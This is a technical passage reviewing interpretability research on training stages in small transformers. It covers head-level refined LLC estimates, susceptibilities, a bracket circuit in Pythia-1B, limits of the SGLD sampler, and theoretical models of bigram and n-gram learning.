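A whole-model LLC curve can't show which part of the network changed at a boundary, so Wang and colleagues estimated the coefficient for one attention head at a time, and for different kinds of text, in the same two-layer model. They call these estimates refined LLCs.

### Restricting the weights or the text

To refine by weights, they split the checkpoint $w^*$ into the weights $v^*$ of one component, such as a head, and all the other weights $u^*$. Only $v$ may vary. To refine by data, they replace the training text with another source $q'$, such as code from GitHub, and use the loss $\ell'$ on that source. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of settings $v$ near $v^*$ for which $\ell'(u^*,v)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of its value at the checkpoint. The refined LLC is

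$$\lambda(w^*;v,q')=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\,\log_2\frac{V(\varepsilon)}{V(\varepsilon/2)}$$

As with the ordinary LLC, this is the number of extra bits needed each time the tolerance halves. The estimator has the same form as before:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\ell'_n(u^*,v)\right]-\ell'_n(u^*,v^*)\right),\qquad p(v)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta\,\ell'_n(u^*,v)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert v-v^*\rVert^2\right\}$$

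In practice, SGLD draws its batches from $q'$ and updates only the chosen component. The result is a weight-refined LLC if the batches come from the training text and only one component is updated, and a data-refined LLC if they come from other text and every weight is updated.

The settings were $n\beta=30$ and $\gamma=200$, with four chains of 200 steps. Localization is therefore slightly stronger, relative to the loss, than in the whole-model estimates, and the same doubts apply about whether the estimator counts slightly curved directions. Wang and colleagues expect the ranking of the heads to be right, but don't vouch for the values. Data refinement adds another difficulty because training on the Pile doesn't minimise the loss on code alone, so at a given checkpoint the loss may slope more steeply for code than for the training text.

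The refined LLCs of the parts don't add up to the LLC of the whole. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives examples with two weights. If the loss is $(u+v)^2$, each weight alone has a coefficient of 1/2, and so does the pair, because the loss depends only on their sum. The whole can also have a larger coefficient than its parts combined, if either part can produce the right output alone. For example, if the output is $a+b-ab$ and $a=b=1$, changing one weight doesn't affect the output, so each weight has a coefficient of 0. Changing both gives a squared error of $u^2v^2$, where $u=a-1$ and $v=b-1$, so the pair has a coefficient of 1/2.

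### How the heads separate

Wang and colleagues first sorted the 16 heads by what they do, without using the LLC. They replaced a head's output with its average over the data (mean ablation), found the 1,000 token positions where the loss rose most, and checked whether those positions fitted a known pattern. One such pattern is the multigram, their term for a common sequence of tokens that may have gaps in it, such as "prevent … from".

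| Type of head | Heads (counting from one) | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 1:2, 1:5 | attend one position back |
| Current-token | 1:6 | attends to its own position |
| Induction | 2:7, 2:8 | copy what followed an earlier occurrence |
| Multigram | the other eleven | predict stored sequences, including matching brackets |

The weight-refined curves of the heads start out similar and then diverge. Wang and colleagues used K-means, an algorithm that groups similar curves, and the groups matched the types of head. This match is less impressive than it sounds, because there are only eight curves per layer, the researchers chose the number of groups by eye, and the usual measures of cluster quality gave no useful guidance. With only two groups in the first layer, K-means puts the previous-token heads, the current-token head and multigram head 1:1 together.

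Three further training runs provide better evidence. Groups fitted to the main run mostly picked out the same types of head in the new runs, although the heads were in different positions and two of the four runs had only one induction head and one previous-token head. The grouping made some mistakes, such as placing a previous-token head in the current-token group in one run.

In the second layer, multigram heads with a higher refined LLC had stored more multigrams. Heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower refined LLCs. This fits the interpretation that the LLC measures how much information is needed to specify the weights.

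The types separate at different times. The next table combines the refined LLCs with ablation scores and K-composition, which measures how strongly one head's output affects a later head's keys.

| When | What changes |
|---|---|
| LM1–LM3 | The curve of head 1:1 departs from those of the other first-layer multigram heads |
| From late LM2 | Ablating the current-token head does more and more damage, with a peak in LM4 |
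| After LM2 | The refined LLCs of the multigram heads begin to fall |
| LM4 | Ablating the previous-token heads or induction head 2:8 does more and more damage |
| LM4 | K-composition rises between the multigram heads of the two layers |
| LM4–LM5 | The current-token head's composition with the second-layer multigram heads surges late in LM4 and drops early in LM5 |

At step 8,500, head 1:1 spreads its attention over the single-space tokens in the preceding text, but by the end of training it is mostly an ordinary multigram head.

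Data refinement separates the two induction heads. Their weight-refined LLCs are nearly identical at the end of training, but on GitHub code the LLC of head 2:7 is clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that 2:7 specialises in patterns common in code. Ablation supported the prediction, because removing 2:7 did the most damage on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters.

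The two heads also develop at different times. On code, the curve for 2:7 peaks several thousand steps after the curve for 2:8. To check this, the researchers ablated each head in turn and computed the in-context learning score of the remaining model. With 2:8 removed, the score depends on 2:7, and it dropped at the time of 2:7's peak. Removing 2:7 gave the matching result for 2:8. The heads therefore develop in two separate steps, which look like one in the whole-model account because no LLC boundary falls between them.

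### A circuit for multigrams

The refined LLCs also pointed to a circuit that the first study hadn't described. A one-layer model can store simple multigrams, but predicting more complicated ones may require heads in both layers to work together. Wang and colleagues reasoned that learning to do this would displace some of the simple multigrams the heads already stored.

To look for this displacement, they trained a one-layer transformer $M$ and used its predictions as the data source. For $n$ contexts of $K$ tokens, the loss became the average KL divergence between the two models' predictions:

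$$\ell_n(w;M)=\frac{1}{n(K-1)}\sum_{i\le n}\sum_{k<K}\mathrm{KL}\left(M(\cdot\mid t^i_{\le k})\,\big\|\,p_w(\cdot\mid t^i_{\le k})\right)$$

A head's refined LLC under this loss roughly measures how much of what a one-layer model can learn is contained in the head's weights. Early in training, it was close to the ordinary weight-refined LLC. The two diverged from about LM3, and the first-layer multigram heads showed some of the largest relative falls. This was surprising, because ablation had shown that these heads were mainly involved in multigrams throughout training.

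Ablation at two checkpoints suggests an explanation. At step 8,500, head 1:8 helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions". By the end of training, closing brackets had replaced those words among the positions it affected most. Head 1:1 at first helped to predict "ago" both in phrases like "years ago" and at the end of words like "Santiago". Later it helped only with the word endings, and head 2:1, which had played no earlier part in predicting "ago" in the phrases, helped with those instead.

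The most direct evidence comes from path patching, which changes the input to one head and leaves the rest of the network alone. Wang and colleagues applied it to head 2:6, which matches brackets. They ran the model with the first-layer multigram heads ablated, saved the output of 2:6, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. On synthetic sentences with nested brackets, this raised the loss from about the time the multigrams moved. With unnested brackets, the loss rose during LM4, but the effect was small by the end of LM5. So head 2:6 depends on the first layer much more for nested brackets than for unnested ones.

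For the other second-layer multigram heads, the evidence is mostly the rise in K-composition during LM4, which shows a stronger connection but not what the connection does. Still, this circuit develops at the same time as the induction circuit, so we can't assume that induction alone causes the changes in the whole-model LLC during LM3 and LM4.

### Whether LM3 is a stable stage

Head-level curves offer a partial explanation for the fall in the whole-model estimate during LM3. In all four of Wang and colleagues' runs, the refined LLCs of the multigram heads begin to fall after LM2. But in some of those runs the whole-model estimate doesn't fall, and LM3 is missing. Presumably the LLCs of other components rise enough to offset the fall in the multigram heads. If so, a plateau in the whole-model curve depends on the balance between rising and falling LLCs, and it can disappear even though the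 heads develop in the same order.

This result conflicts with Hoogland and colleagues' later repeat runs, all five of which have an LM3. The sampler settings differed, and they seem to matter. Using data-refined estimates for the main run, Wang and colleagues found that the fall came at steps 5,500–8,000 for some kinds of text, instead of 6,500–8,500, and flattened out for others. They attribute this more to the settings than to the text, in particular to the increase in $n\beta$ from about 23 to 30. If they are right, a modest change of settings can move a boundary by 1,000 steps, and agreement between runs measured with one set of settings is weaker support for LM3 than it appeared.

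Wang and colleagues also compared the LLC estimate with curvature in the language model, measured by the trace of the Hessian. The trace changes at the ends of LM1 and LM3 but doesn't separate LM2 from LM3. After LM4 the trace keeps rising, while the LLC estimate almost levels off, so the estimate isn't just a rescaled trace. This doesn't prove that the estimate detects degeneracy, because in the quadratic formula a direction that is already steep contributes close to 1/2 however much steeper it becomes. The trace can therefore grow while the estimate barely changes.

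The same comparison shows a problem with the sampler. The largest curvature the researchers found during training was about 5,000, though they probably estimated it from only a few texts. With their settings, plain SGLD is stable in a quadratic basin only up to a curvature of about 127. In directions with higher curvature, the chain must overshoot until it reaches weights where the loss rises less steeply, so it can't be sampling the basin around the checkpoint.

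### Susceptibilities

A refined LLC on code measures how tightly code constrains a head. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the term "susceptibility" for how a head's estimate would respond if the training data contained slightly more code. The term comes from physics, where it describes how a material responds to a weak field.

Let $L$ be the loss on the original data and $L'$ the loss on the new source. A mixture with a fraction $h$ of the new source has the loss $L^h=(1-h)L+hL'$. Suppose we draw weights with probability proportional to $e^{-n\beta L^h}$ and average some quantity $\phi$ over the draws. Differentiating this average gives

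$$\frac{d\langle\phi\rangle}{dh}\Big|_{h=0}=-n\beta\,\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi,\;L'-L\right)$$

and the susceptibility is this derivative divided by $n\beta$:

$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}\left(\phi,\;L'-L\right)$$

The covariance uses only samples drawn with the original data, so the same samples can be reused for many changes in the data. For a head, $\phi$ is the rise in the original loss when only that head's weights move. The average of $\phi$ is closely related to the head's refined LLC, so Baker and colleagues describe $\chi$ as a kind of rate of change of the LLC.

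The new source can even be a single token in its context. Suppose the disturbances to an induction head that raise the overall loss also make the second "ley" in the Dursley text less likely. The covariance is then positive and the susceptibility negative, and Baker and colleagues say that the head expresses this continuation. A positive susceptibility means that the head suppresses it, perhaps by making another continuation more likely. They first subtract the average over tokens, so the signs are relative to that average.

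They computed these values for all 16 heads on 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and applied principal component analysis to each layer. The first component explains 95 percent of the variance in layer 1 and 99 percent in layer 2. It is nearly uniform across heads and mainly separates the ends of words from their beginnings. The second component explains only 1.8 and 0.4 percent, but it separates the heads of the induction circuit, including the current-token head, from the others. The same split appeared in all four training runs. This is a good check that the method can find a known circuit, though someone who didn't know the circuit might have ignored such a small component.

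*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) followed the susceptibilities through training. Each token in its context has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. The researchers plotted the tokens as a cloud of points using UMAP, which places tokens with similar values close together. At step 900, the end of LM1, the cloud is thin and different kinds of token barely separate. During LM2 and LM3, tokens that begin words and tokens that end them move towards opposite ends of the cloud, and some of the spacing tokens (spaces and line breaks) leave its main body. Tokens that complete an induction pattern separate as the induction circuit forms.

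This adds two developments to the account of LM2 and LM3. First, the heads come to treat the beginnings and ends of words differently. Essential dynamics found a similar contrast along the main axis of the model's outputs, so it may be a broad feature of this model rather than specific to step 7,000. The second is what Wang and colleagues call the spacing fin, a group of points they associate with counting space tokens. Head 1:1's attention to spaces at step 8,500 may be part of the same development. Both developments depend partly on the tokenizer, since a 5,000-token vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

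The embryology paper takes its main checkpoints from the stage boundaries, so it doesn't test them independently. It also puts the ends of LM3 and LM4 at steps 9,000 and 17,500, each 500 steps later than the published boundaries. Susceptibilities rely on SGLD, and Baker and colleagues say the effect of its settings is poorly understood.

### A known circuit in Pythia-1B

For larger models, the main difficulty is finding something to check the geometry against. Ji, Wang and Sun studied Pythia-1B, a language model with 154 public checkpoints. It has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 components. The task was to close nested brackets of up to four types. At the end of training, the model's top prediction is the correct closing bracket only 59.5 percent of the time. In most other cases it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually allowed. When only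 the four closing brackets are compared, the model ranks the correct one first 86 percent of the time.

They identified a circuit of 26 components using only interventions. Its parts encode the token, track which brackets are open, retrieve the type needed, convert it into a closing bracket and adjust the final prediction. Removing the directions that store the open brackets cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4 to 14.8 percent. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 percent.

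For the geometry, Ji and colleagues replaced the loss with the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They measured each weight in units of the typical size of weights in its matrix, moved one component at a time, and kept only movements that preserved the predictions. The KL divergence could be at most 0.02 nats, for example. For small random movements of size $r$, the average divergence is

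$$r^2A+r^4B+\dots$$

Here $A$ is half the trace of the Fisher matrix, which equals the Hessian at the checkpoint for this loss, and $B$ is the first correction beyond curvature.

They then tested whether the geometry changes when a component becomes more important, measuring importance by how much predictions change when the component's output is set to zero. They computed rank correlations between changes in geometry and changes in importance from one checkpoint to the next, controlling for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The table gives medians over the 144 components.

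| Quantity | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the median effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |

Changes in a component's Fisher trace correlate positively with changes in its causal effect for 97 percent of components. But the trace tracks the model-wide trend just as well as it tracks the component's own effect. The correlation is still 0.26 when the trace is paired with the effect of another component chosen at random. Most of the agreement therefore comes from changes shared across the whole model.

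The gain Fisher measures how sharply the predictions change when a component's output is scaled up or down slightly. Its correlation of 0.97 is unsurprising, since setting the output to zero is the same as scaling it all the way down.

The count is the closest of the three to an LLC, because it is what the estimator would return if the loss were purely quadratic and the pull towards the checkpoint were weak, so that each sufficiently curved direction contributed nearly 1/2. Changes in the count have a correlation of 0.47 with the components' effects for the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that the components inside the circuit grow in importance by acting more strongly along directions that are already constrained. In the simplest case, an output $s\theta$ with unit noise has an LLC of 1/2 for every nonzero $s$, but the effect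 of removing it is $s^2/2$, so a component can become far more important without any change in its LLC.

The count also keeps growing as the pull towards the checkpoint weakens relative to the loss, because there is no gap between constrained and free directions. The correction beyond curvature is only about 0.03 percent of the estimate at one of the larger settings tested. So as long as the predictions are preserved, the estimate in Pythia-1B reflects curvature almost entirely, and the LLC's theoretical advantage, that it can distinguish quartic directions from quadratic ones, makes little difference here.

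A bend in one head's refined LLC curve need not mean that the head itself has changed. Ji and colleagues combined weights from neighbouring checkpoints to see where changes in a component's Fisher trace came from. Later parts of the network accounted for 44 percent of the change, earlier parts for 35 percent, and the component's own weights for 21 percent.

Similar problems arise with groups of components. The eight first-layer heads can partly replace each other, so ablating all of them does much more damage than the separate ablations suggest. The sum of their Fisher traces correlates with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the joint effect (0.03). Measuring pairs of components together recovers a little of the missing information. For 43 pairs chosen from the circuit, a measure of how one component alters the response to the other correlated at about 0.15 with the extra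 effect of ablating both, compared with 0.05 for control pairs.

The study covers one model and one artificial task. At the final checkpoint, an LLC estimate ranked the components similarly to ablation on that task (correlation 0.64), but the correlation was only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. Even the 0.64 is weak evidence about the LLC specifically, because at the settings used the estimate ranked the components almost identically to the Fisher trace (0.997). Measuring the weights in different units and disturbing them by a different amount raised the correlations with ablation to 0.86 on the artificial task and 0.56 on natural text.

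### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues restricted the movements because SGLD didn't stay near the checkpoint. They ran it on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints, with two chains each. The table gives the median distance the weights moved, in units of their typical size, and the average loss on closing brackets in the full-model runs at the final checkpoint. That loss was 1.38 nats before SGLD moved the weights.

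| Setting | Distance moved | Chains that preserved the predictions | Loss during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $\gamma=100$, step size 0.00001 | 3.0 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| Standard, $\gamma=100$, step size 0.0001 | 6.9 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| Weak localization, $\gamma$ at most 0.1 | 4.8 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| Very strong localization, $\gamma=1{,}000{,}000$ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

With standard settings, the sampler's noise moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size. The loss could still fall below its starting value because the gradient was training the model on the sampler's small batch of text, which made the LLC estimate negative in nearly all conditions. With weak localization, the loss approached 10.8 nats, the loss from guessing evenly over the whole vocabulary.

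Keeping the weights close to the checkpoint requires a localization strength $\gamma$ of about 700,000. At that strength the loss has almost no influence on the samples, which are essentially Gaussian noise around the checkpoint. In the quadratic formula, the estimate is then proportional to the trace of the Hessian. Tuning $\gamma$ therefore either leaves the sampled models badly damaged or turns the estimate into a measure of curvature.

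In the weakly localized runs, the full-model estimate had a correlation of about 0.99 with the negative of the loss across all 154 checkpoints. This is because the estimate is the loss after the weights are disturbed minus the checkpoint's loss. If disturbing the weights always ruins the model to about the same degree, the first term is nearly constant, and the estimate rises whenever the model improves. The correlation was much weaker after step 2,000, so most of it comes from early training, when the loss falls steeply.

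The two-layer model may have the same problem. With $\gamma=100$, its sampler shifts weights in flat directions by about 0.1. A matrix that takes 256 inputs and preserves their scale has entries of around 0.06, so these shifts are probably larger than a typical weight.

In the earlier stage figures, the average loss at the disturbed weights fell by about 1.1 nats during LM1, so the estimate there isn't just an inverted loss curve. During LM4 that average stayed the same, so the estimate can't be distinguished from an inverted loss curve. Its rise in LM4 therefore adds no evidence about degeneracy beyond the fact that the model improved. An inverted loss curve couldn't produce the fall in LM3, since the loss falls in every stage, but some of Wang and colleagues' runs lack LM3.

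The Pythia-1B result can't be applied directly to the two-layer model, because Pythia-1B is about 300 times larger and the settings differ. Researchers could run the same check on the two-layer model with little compute by recording how far the weights move and how much the predictions change at each checkpoint.

### Measurements in larger models

Researchers have applied these methods beyond the two-layer model. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) computes 780,000 susceptibility vectors for Pythia-14M and finds clusters of tokens that correspond to hundreds of patterns, from sentence openings to mathematical notation and code. It reports that this structure persists across model sizes. The clusters show what a trained model has learned, but not the order in which it learned it.

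Ji and colleagues also report that Urdshals and colleagues (2026) studied the link between the LLC and compression in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and that related methods were separately applied to a reward model with 9 billion. But when Ji and colleagues review what LLC curves have shown about stages of learning, they cite such findings only for small transformers.

Their own measurements of Pythia-1B cover all of training but don't divide it into stages. The Fisher trace of every component falls, by a median factor of 9.4, and rises again late in training. The ratio $B/A$ peaks between steps 128 and 512 and then declines. Most components share these broad trends, and nothing yet links them to LM1 to LM5. A plateau search could also miss a short early stage, because Pythia's public checkpoints are about 1,000 steps apart after step 512 and the stage could begin and end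 between two of them.

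## Bigram and n-gram stages: what theory predicts and what was detected

Solvable models, simplified networks whose training can be worked out mathematically, offer a separate check on LM1 and LM2. Several predict a bigram stage, for either corpus bigrams, which the two-layer model learned in LM1, or in-context bigrams, which it learned much later.

### Why corpus bigrams come first

The shortest path through an attention-only transformer runs from the current token's embedding directly to the unembedding. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) shows why the model learns this path first. In the paper's model, each token has its own direction in the residual stream, and each layer's query and key weights are merged into one attention matrix. The model starts from very small weights and is trained by plain gradient descent on natural text.

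At the start, the model gives every next token the same probability and the heads contribute nothing. The gradient then pushes the output matrix's entry for tokens $a$ and $b$ in proportion to

$$P(a)\left(q(b\mid a)-\frac{1}{|V|}\right)$$

where $P(a)$ is the frequency of $a$, $q(b\mid a)$ is the corpus bigram estimate, and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The very first step therefore moves the model towards corpus bigrams. The value matrices can affect the predictions only through the output matrix, so they get a useful gradient only once the output matrix has grown. The attention weights need both the output and the value matrices. After $s$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, the weights have grown roughly as follows.

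| Weights | Growth | Statistic they pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Output matrix | $s\eta$ | corpus bigrams |
| Value matrices | $s^2\eta^2/2$ | which tokens tend to occur anywhere earlier in the text |
| Attention and position weights | $s^4\eta^4/8$ | which tokens and distances help to predict the next token |

If $s\eta$ is 0.01, the three growth factors are 0.01, 0.00005 and about 0.000000001.

Hoogland and colleagues found that removing the position vectors made almost no difference before step 900, which fits the predicted late growth of the position weights. This agreement is partly automatic, because a model that predicts from the current token alone doesn't use positions. The middle row of the table gives a more distinctive prediction. Before a head learns where to attend, it averages over the whole context, and its value matrix can already learn that "pond" earlier in a story makes "fish"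 more likely. Hoogland and colleagues did not measure this, so it could have happened undetected during LM1 or LM2.

The theorem covers only the beginning of training. With the settings of the Hoogland run (two layers, a context of 1,024 tokens and a learning rate of 0.001), its guarantee would end after 19 steps, when the model's predictions have barely changed. In practice, the weights stay close to the theory for longer. Im and colleagues trained a three-layer model on simple children's stories. After 100 passes through the data, the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35, and every weight matrix still had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the theorem's prediction. In Pythia-1.4B, which has MLP layers, the token representations also agreed strongly with the theory early in training.

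The growth rates don't directly apply to the two-layer language model, for two reasons. AdamW divides each weight's gradient by its recent size, so a weight with a tiny gradient can move almost as fast as one with a large gradient, and the powers of $\eta$ no longer hold. The language model also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, and the gradient of each depends on the other. The dependence between the parts still applies. A head can't learn a useful attention pattern until the information it moves has some effect on the output.

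The formula also suggests a step before bigrams. If the next token didn't depend on the current one, the push would be $P(a)(P(b)-1/|V|)$, which favours frequent tokens. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) reports this step in several language models. Their predictions approached the overall word frequencies, then came closest to the corpus bigrams, then moved away from both. The turn away from bigrams resembles the minimum of the bigram score at step 900, and it occurred both in models that read left to right and in models that use context on both sides. LM1 is therefore unlikely to be specific to attention-only transformers.

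### How long bigrams take to learn

Text has a few very common words and many rare ones. Under Zipf's law, the $k$-th most common word has a frequency proportional to $1/k$. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) derives how this affects the time needed to learn a bigram table. The model is a single matrix trained with squared error on all the data at once, and the paper assumes that the next-word frequencies after each word also follow Zipf's law.

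Each word's row of the table then learns independently, at a speed set by how common the word is. With a step size suited to the most common word, one step of gradient descent multiplies the error in the $k$-th row by $1-1/k$. After ten steps, the row for the tenth word has 35 percent of its error left, while the row for the thousandth has 99 percent. For a vocabulary of $d$ words, the share of the reducible loss that remains after $t$ steps is approximately

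$$1-\frac{\log 2t}{\log d}$$

With 5,000 tokens, every doubling of the number of steps removes another 8 percent of the original amount.

They also analysed sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount at each step and is a common stand-in for Adam. It handles rare words much better. It needs about $\tfrac12\tau\sqrt d$ steps to remove all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the reducible loss, where $\varepsilon\approx1/(1+1.64\tau^2)$. Setting $d$ to the vocabulary size of the small model and then of full GPT-2 gives these step counts.

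| Vocabulary | Loss remaining | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 10% | 1,070 | 80 |
| 5,000 | 5% | 1,630 | 120 |
| 50,000 | 10% | 8,470 | 260 |
| 50,000 | 5% | 14,550 | 380 |

Step 900 lies between the two estimates for the small vocabulary, but the range is too wide to confirm much. Sign descent, the closer match to AdamW, predicts a bigram stage about a tenth as long as LM1. The step counts also aren't directly comparable. In the linear model, the weights are the predicted probabilities themselves, so none has to move by more than 1, and the step size is chosen to suit the length of the run. The language model has to build up logits through two matrices at a fixed learning rate.

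The scaling with vocabulary is a better test. Going from 5,000 to 50,000 tokens should make the bigram stage about 3.2 times as long under sign descent and about 8 times as long under gradient descent. If LM1 follows either rule, it would end at about step 2,800 (sign descent) or 7,100 (gradient descent) instead of step 900. These estimates add a prediction about timing to Hoogland and colleagues' suspicion that the boundary would be fainter with a larger vocabulary.

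A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain the length of LM1. If the small vocabulary follows Zipf's law exactly, its rarest token appears about twice in each training batch, or about 2,000 times by step 900. Most possible token pairs are far rarer, but the optimizer is a more likely limit on learning a typical row.

The linear model's bigram stage also has no natural end before the model has learned the whole vocabulary. Under gradient descent, the loss falls linearly with the logarithm of training time as the model learns rarer and rarer words. A boundary at step 900 therefore requires a second process, such as the heads starting to use position, to overtake the first. No existing theory predicts when that crossover happens in a model trained with AdamW.

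### One sequence, two kinds of bigram

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the context so far is

A B A C A B A B C A

Suppose that across the whole training text, A is followed by A 10 percent of the time, by B 20 percent and by C 70 percent. After an A, a model that has learned corpus bigrams predicts C, whatever came earlier in the context.

The context itself favors B as the next token. B followed three of the four earlier occurrences of A. The last two tokens, "C A", have occurred once before, also followed by B. Swapping B and C throughout the context separates the two kinds of statistic.

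| Predictor | A, B, C in the original | A, B, C after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus bigram | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.70 |
| In-context unigram | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 |
| In-context bigram | 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| In-context trigram | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

The corpus prediction needs only the direct path from embedding to unembedding, while the in-context bigram needs the induction circuit.

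The Markov chains in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* give a model almost no corpus-wide bigram statistics to learn. Every training sequence comes from a new chain with randomly drawn transition probabilities. With two symbols, a symbol has a 59 percent chance of being repeated, averaged over all the chains, because chains that spend a lot of time on one symbol tend to stay on it. That one number determines the entire corpus bigram table, so a model trained on this data has no LM1 stage to go through.

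| Stage in the Markov-chain models | What it requires | Nearest stage of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prediction | nothing | start of training |
| In-context unigrams | even attention over the context | unknown, since no score measured it |
| In-context bigrams | an induction circuit | LM4 |
| In-context trigrams | heads that look one and two tokens back | unknown |

Hoogland and colleagues cite these experiments as showing a progression similar to their language model's. The progressions are similar only in that simple predictions come before complicated ones, since the bigram stage of the Markov-chain models corresponds to LM4, not LM1.

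### Why the Markov-chain models pass through unigrams

To explain their stages, Edelman and colleagues reduced the two-layer transformer to two sets of weights. The vector $v$ determines how far back the first layer looks, with $v_1$ for the token itself and $v_2$ for the one before it. The matrix $W$ determines which tokens the second layer treats as a match. At position $p$, the score for predicting token $i$ is

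$$\sum_{q\le p:\;x_q=i}\;\sum_j v_j\,W(x_p,\,x_{q-j+1})$$

If only $v_2$ is nonzero and $W$ is the identity matrix, this counts how often $i$ followed the current token, so the result is the in-context bigram. If only $v_1$ is nonzero and every entry of $W$ is equal, it counts how often $i$ has appeared, which is the in-context unigram.

The calculation starts with all weights equal and follows the first two steps of gradient descent for two symbols, using a margin loss instead of cross-entropy. The first step changes the diagonal entries of $W$ about four times as much as the others, so the second layer begins to match identical tokens. The first layer has learned nothing useful yet, because the gradient favours $v_1$ most. $v_2$ becomes the largest entry of $v$ only after the second step, because looking one token back doesn't reduce the loss until the second layer has begun to match tokens.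 If $W$ changes slowly, the model passes through the unigram solution in the meantime, with a nearly uniform $W$ and a large $v_1$.

An experiment supports the idea that unigrams slow the model's learning. When the researchers changed the chains so that counting single symbols gave no advantage, full transformers learned in-context bigrams much faster, without a long plateau. But the calculation doesn't explain how long the plateau lasts in ordinary training. The reduced model spends little or no time at the unigram solution, although it can represent that solution.

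### Why the gradient nearly vanishes at a shorter n-gram

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies the plateaus themselves, using data in which the next token depends on the previous $n-1$ tokens through a rule that changes with each sequence. Its simplified transformer keeps the outputs of different heads in separate blocks instead of adding them. Each first-layer head attends based on position alone, and the second layer has a single head.

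Such a network can compute the in-context n-gram by using the first layer to record each position's recent history. The first head copies the token one place back, the next copies the token two places back, and so on up to $n-1$. The second layer compares the current history with all the earlier ones, attends equally to the positions where they match, and averages the tokens found there. Switching off the heads that look back $k$ or more places shortens the history, so the network computes a $k$-gram instead.

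The gradient almost vanishes at the shorter $k$-gram because the model's errors cancel on average. Suppose the true probability of B is 0.9 after "C A" and 0.6 after "B A", and the two histories are equally common. A model that uses only the final A does best by predicting 0.75, which is 0.15 too low after "C A" and 0.15 too high after "B A". With the relevant head switched off, a small change to any weight has the same effect on both predictions, so the two errors' contributions to the gradient cancel. Using one more token of context would lower the loss, but no small step in that direction lowers it to first order.

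Varre and colleagues proved that the gradient at these points approaches zero as the context gets longer and the attention weights get larger. They call the points near-stationary because the gradient is exactly zero only in the limit. In a test with trigrams over five tokens, both first-layer heads started with uniform attention, then attended to the previous token while the loss plateaued. One head later switched to the token two places back, and the loss dropped.

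This explains why a model that reaches a shorter n-gram predictor might stay there for some time. It doesn't show that training must reach one, or predict how long the model will stay. It also doesn't determine the order of the stages, because under certain assumptions predictors that skip the nearest token and match only a more distant one are near-stationary too.

The argument about cancelling errors also applies to corpus statistics, though Varre and colleagues don't use it that way. The gradient of the loss is zero when the two-layer language model has the best bigram table its direct path can express and the value and output matrices of every head are zero. Changing either matrix alone has no effect, because the other still multiplies the result by zero. In the real run, the heads start with random weights and always contribute something, so training can pass this point at a distance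 without stopping. Im and colleagues' model has no such point, because it uses a single matrix where the language model uses two, and that matrix starts to grow immediately.

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, give a reason to doubt that the stages have to be separate at all. They studied the finished circuit rather than the order of learning, and found that it blends n-grams of different lengths. When the circuit matches one token of history, each earlier position gets a weight of $e^\beta$ if its history matches and 1 if it doesn't, where $\beta$ is the strength of the attention weights. In the sequence above, the probability of B is then

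$$\frac{3e^\beta}{4e^\beta+5}$$

This rises from 0.33 at $\beta=0$ to 0.51 at $\beta=1$ and 0.64 at $\beta=2$, and approaches 0.75 as $\beta$ grows. At $\beta=0$ the model counts tokens, and at large $\beta$ it computes the in-context bigram. A continuous path connects the two, so a model whose attention grew steadily could move along it without any sudden change in its predictions.

### Longer n-grams stored in the weights

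Explaining LM2 requires a theory of longer sequences whose statistics are shared across the whole corpus. The closest is in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026). Its data also come from Markov chains, but every sequence follows the same rule, so the model can store that rule in its weights. The next token depends on the previous 12, divided into three groups of four, and the most recent group has the strongest influence.

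The researchers trained transformers with one layer and three heads. At first all three heads attended to the most recent group. By step 300 one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The researchers call the early phase competitive, because the heads all learn the same pattern, and the later phase cooperative. Over the same period, the model's predictions first approximated those of a model limited to four tokens of context, then those of a model limited to eight.

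They showed mathematically how this happens in a simplified regression version of the task. Heads that start out almost identical receive almost identical gradients, so they move together towards the strongest pattern. Small differences eventually let one head break away, and the others make up for what it no longer contributes. When the heads started out exactly identical, none broke away, and the model learned only one pattern.

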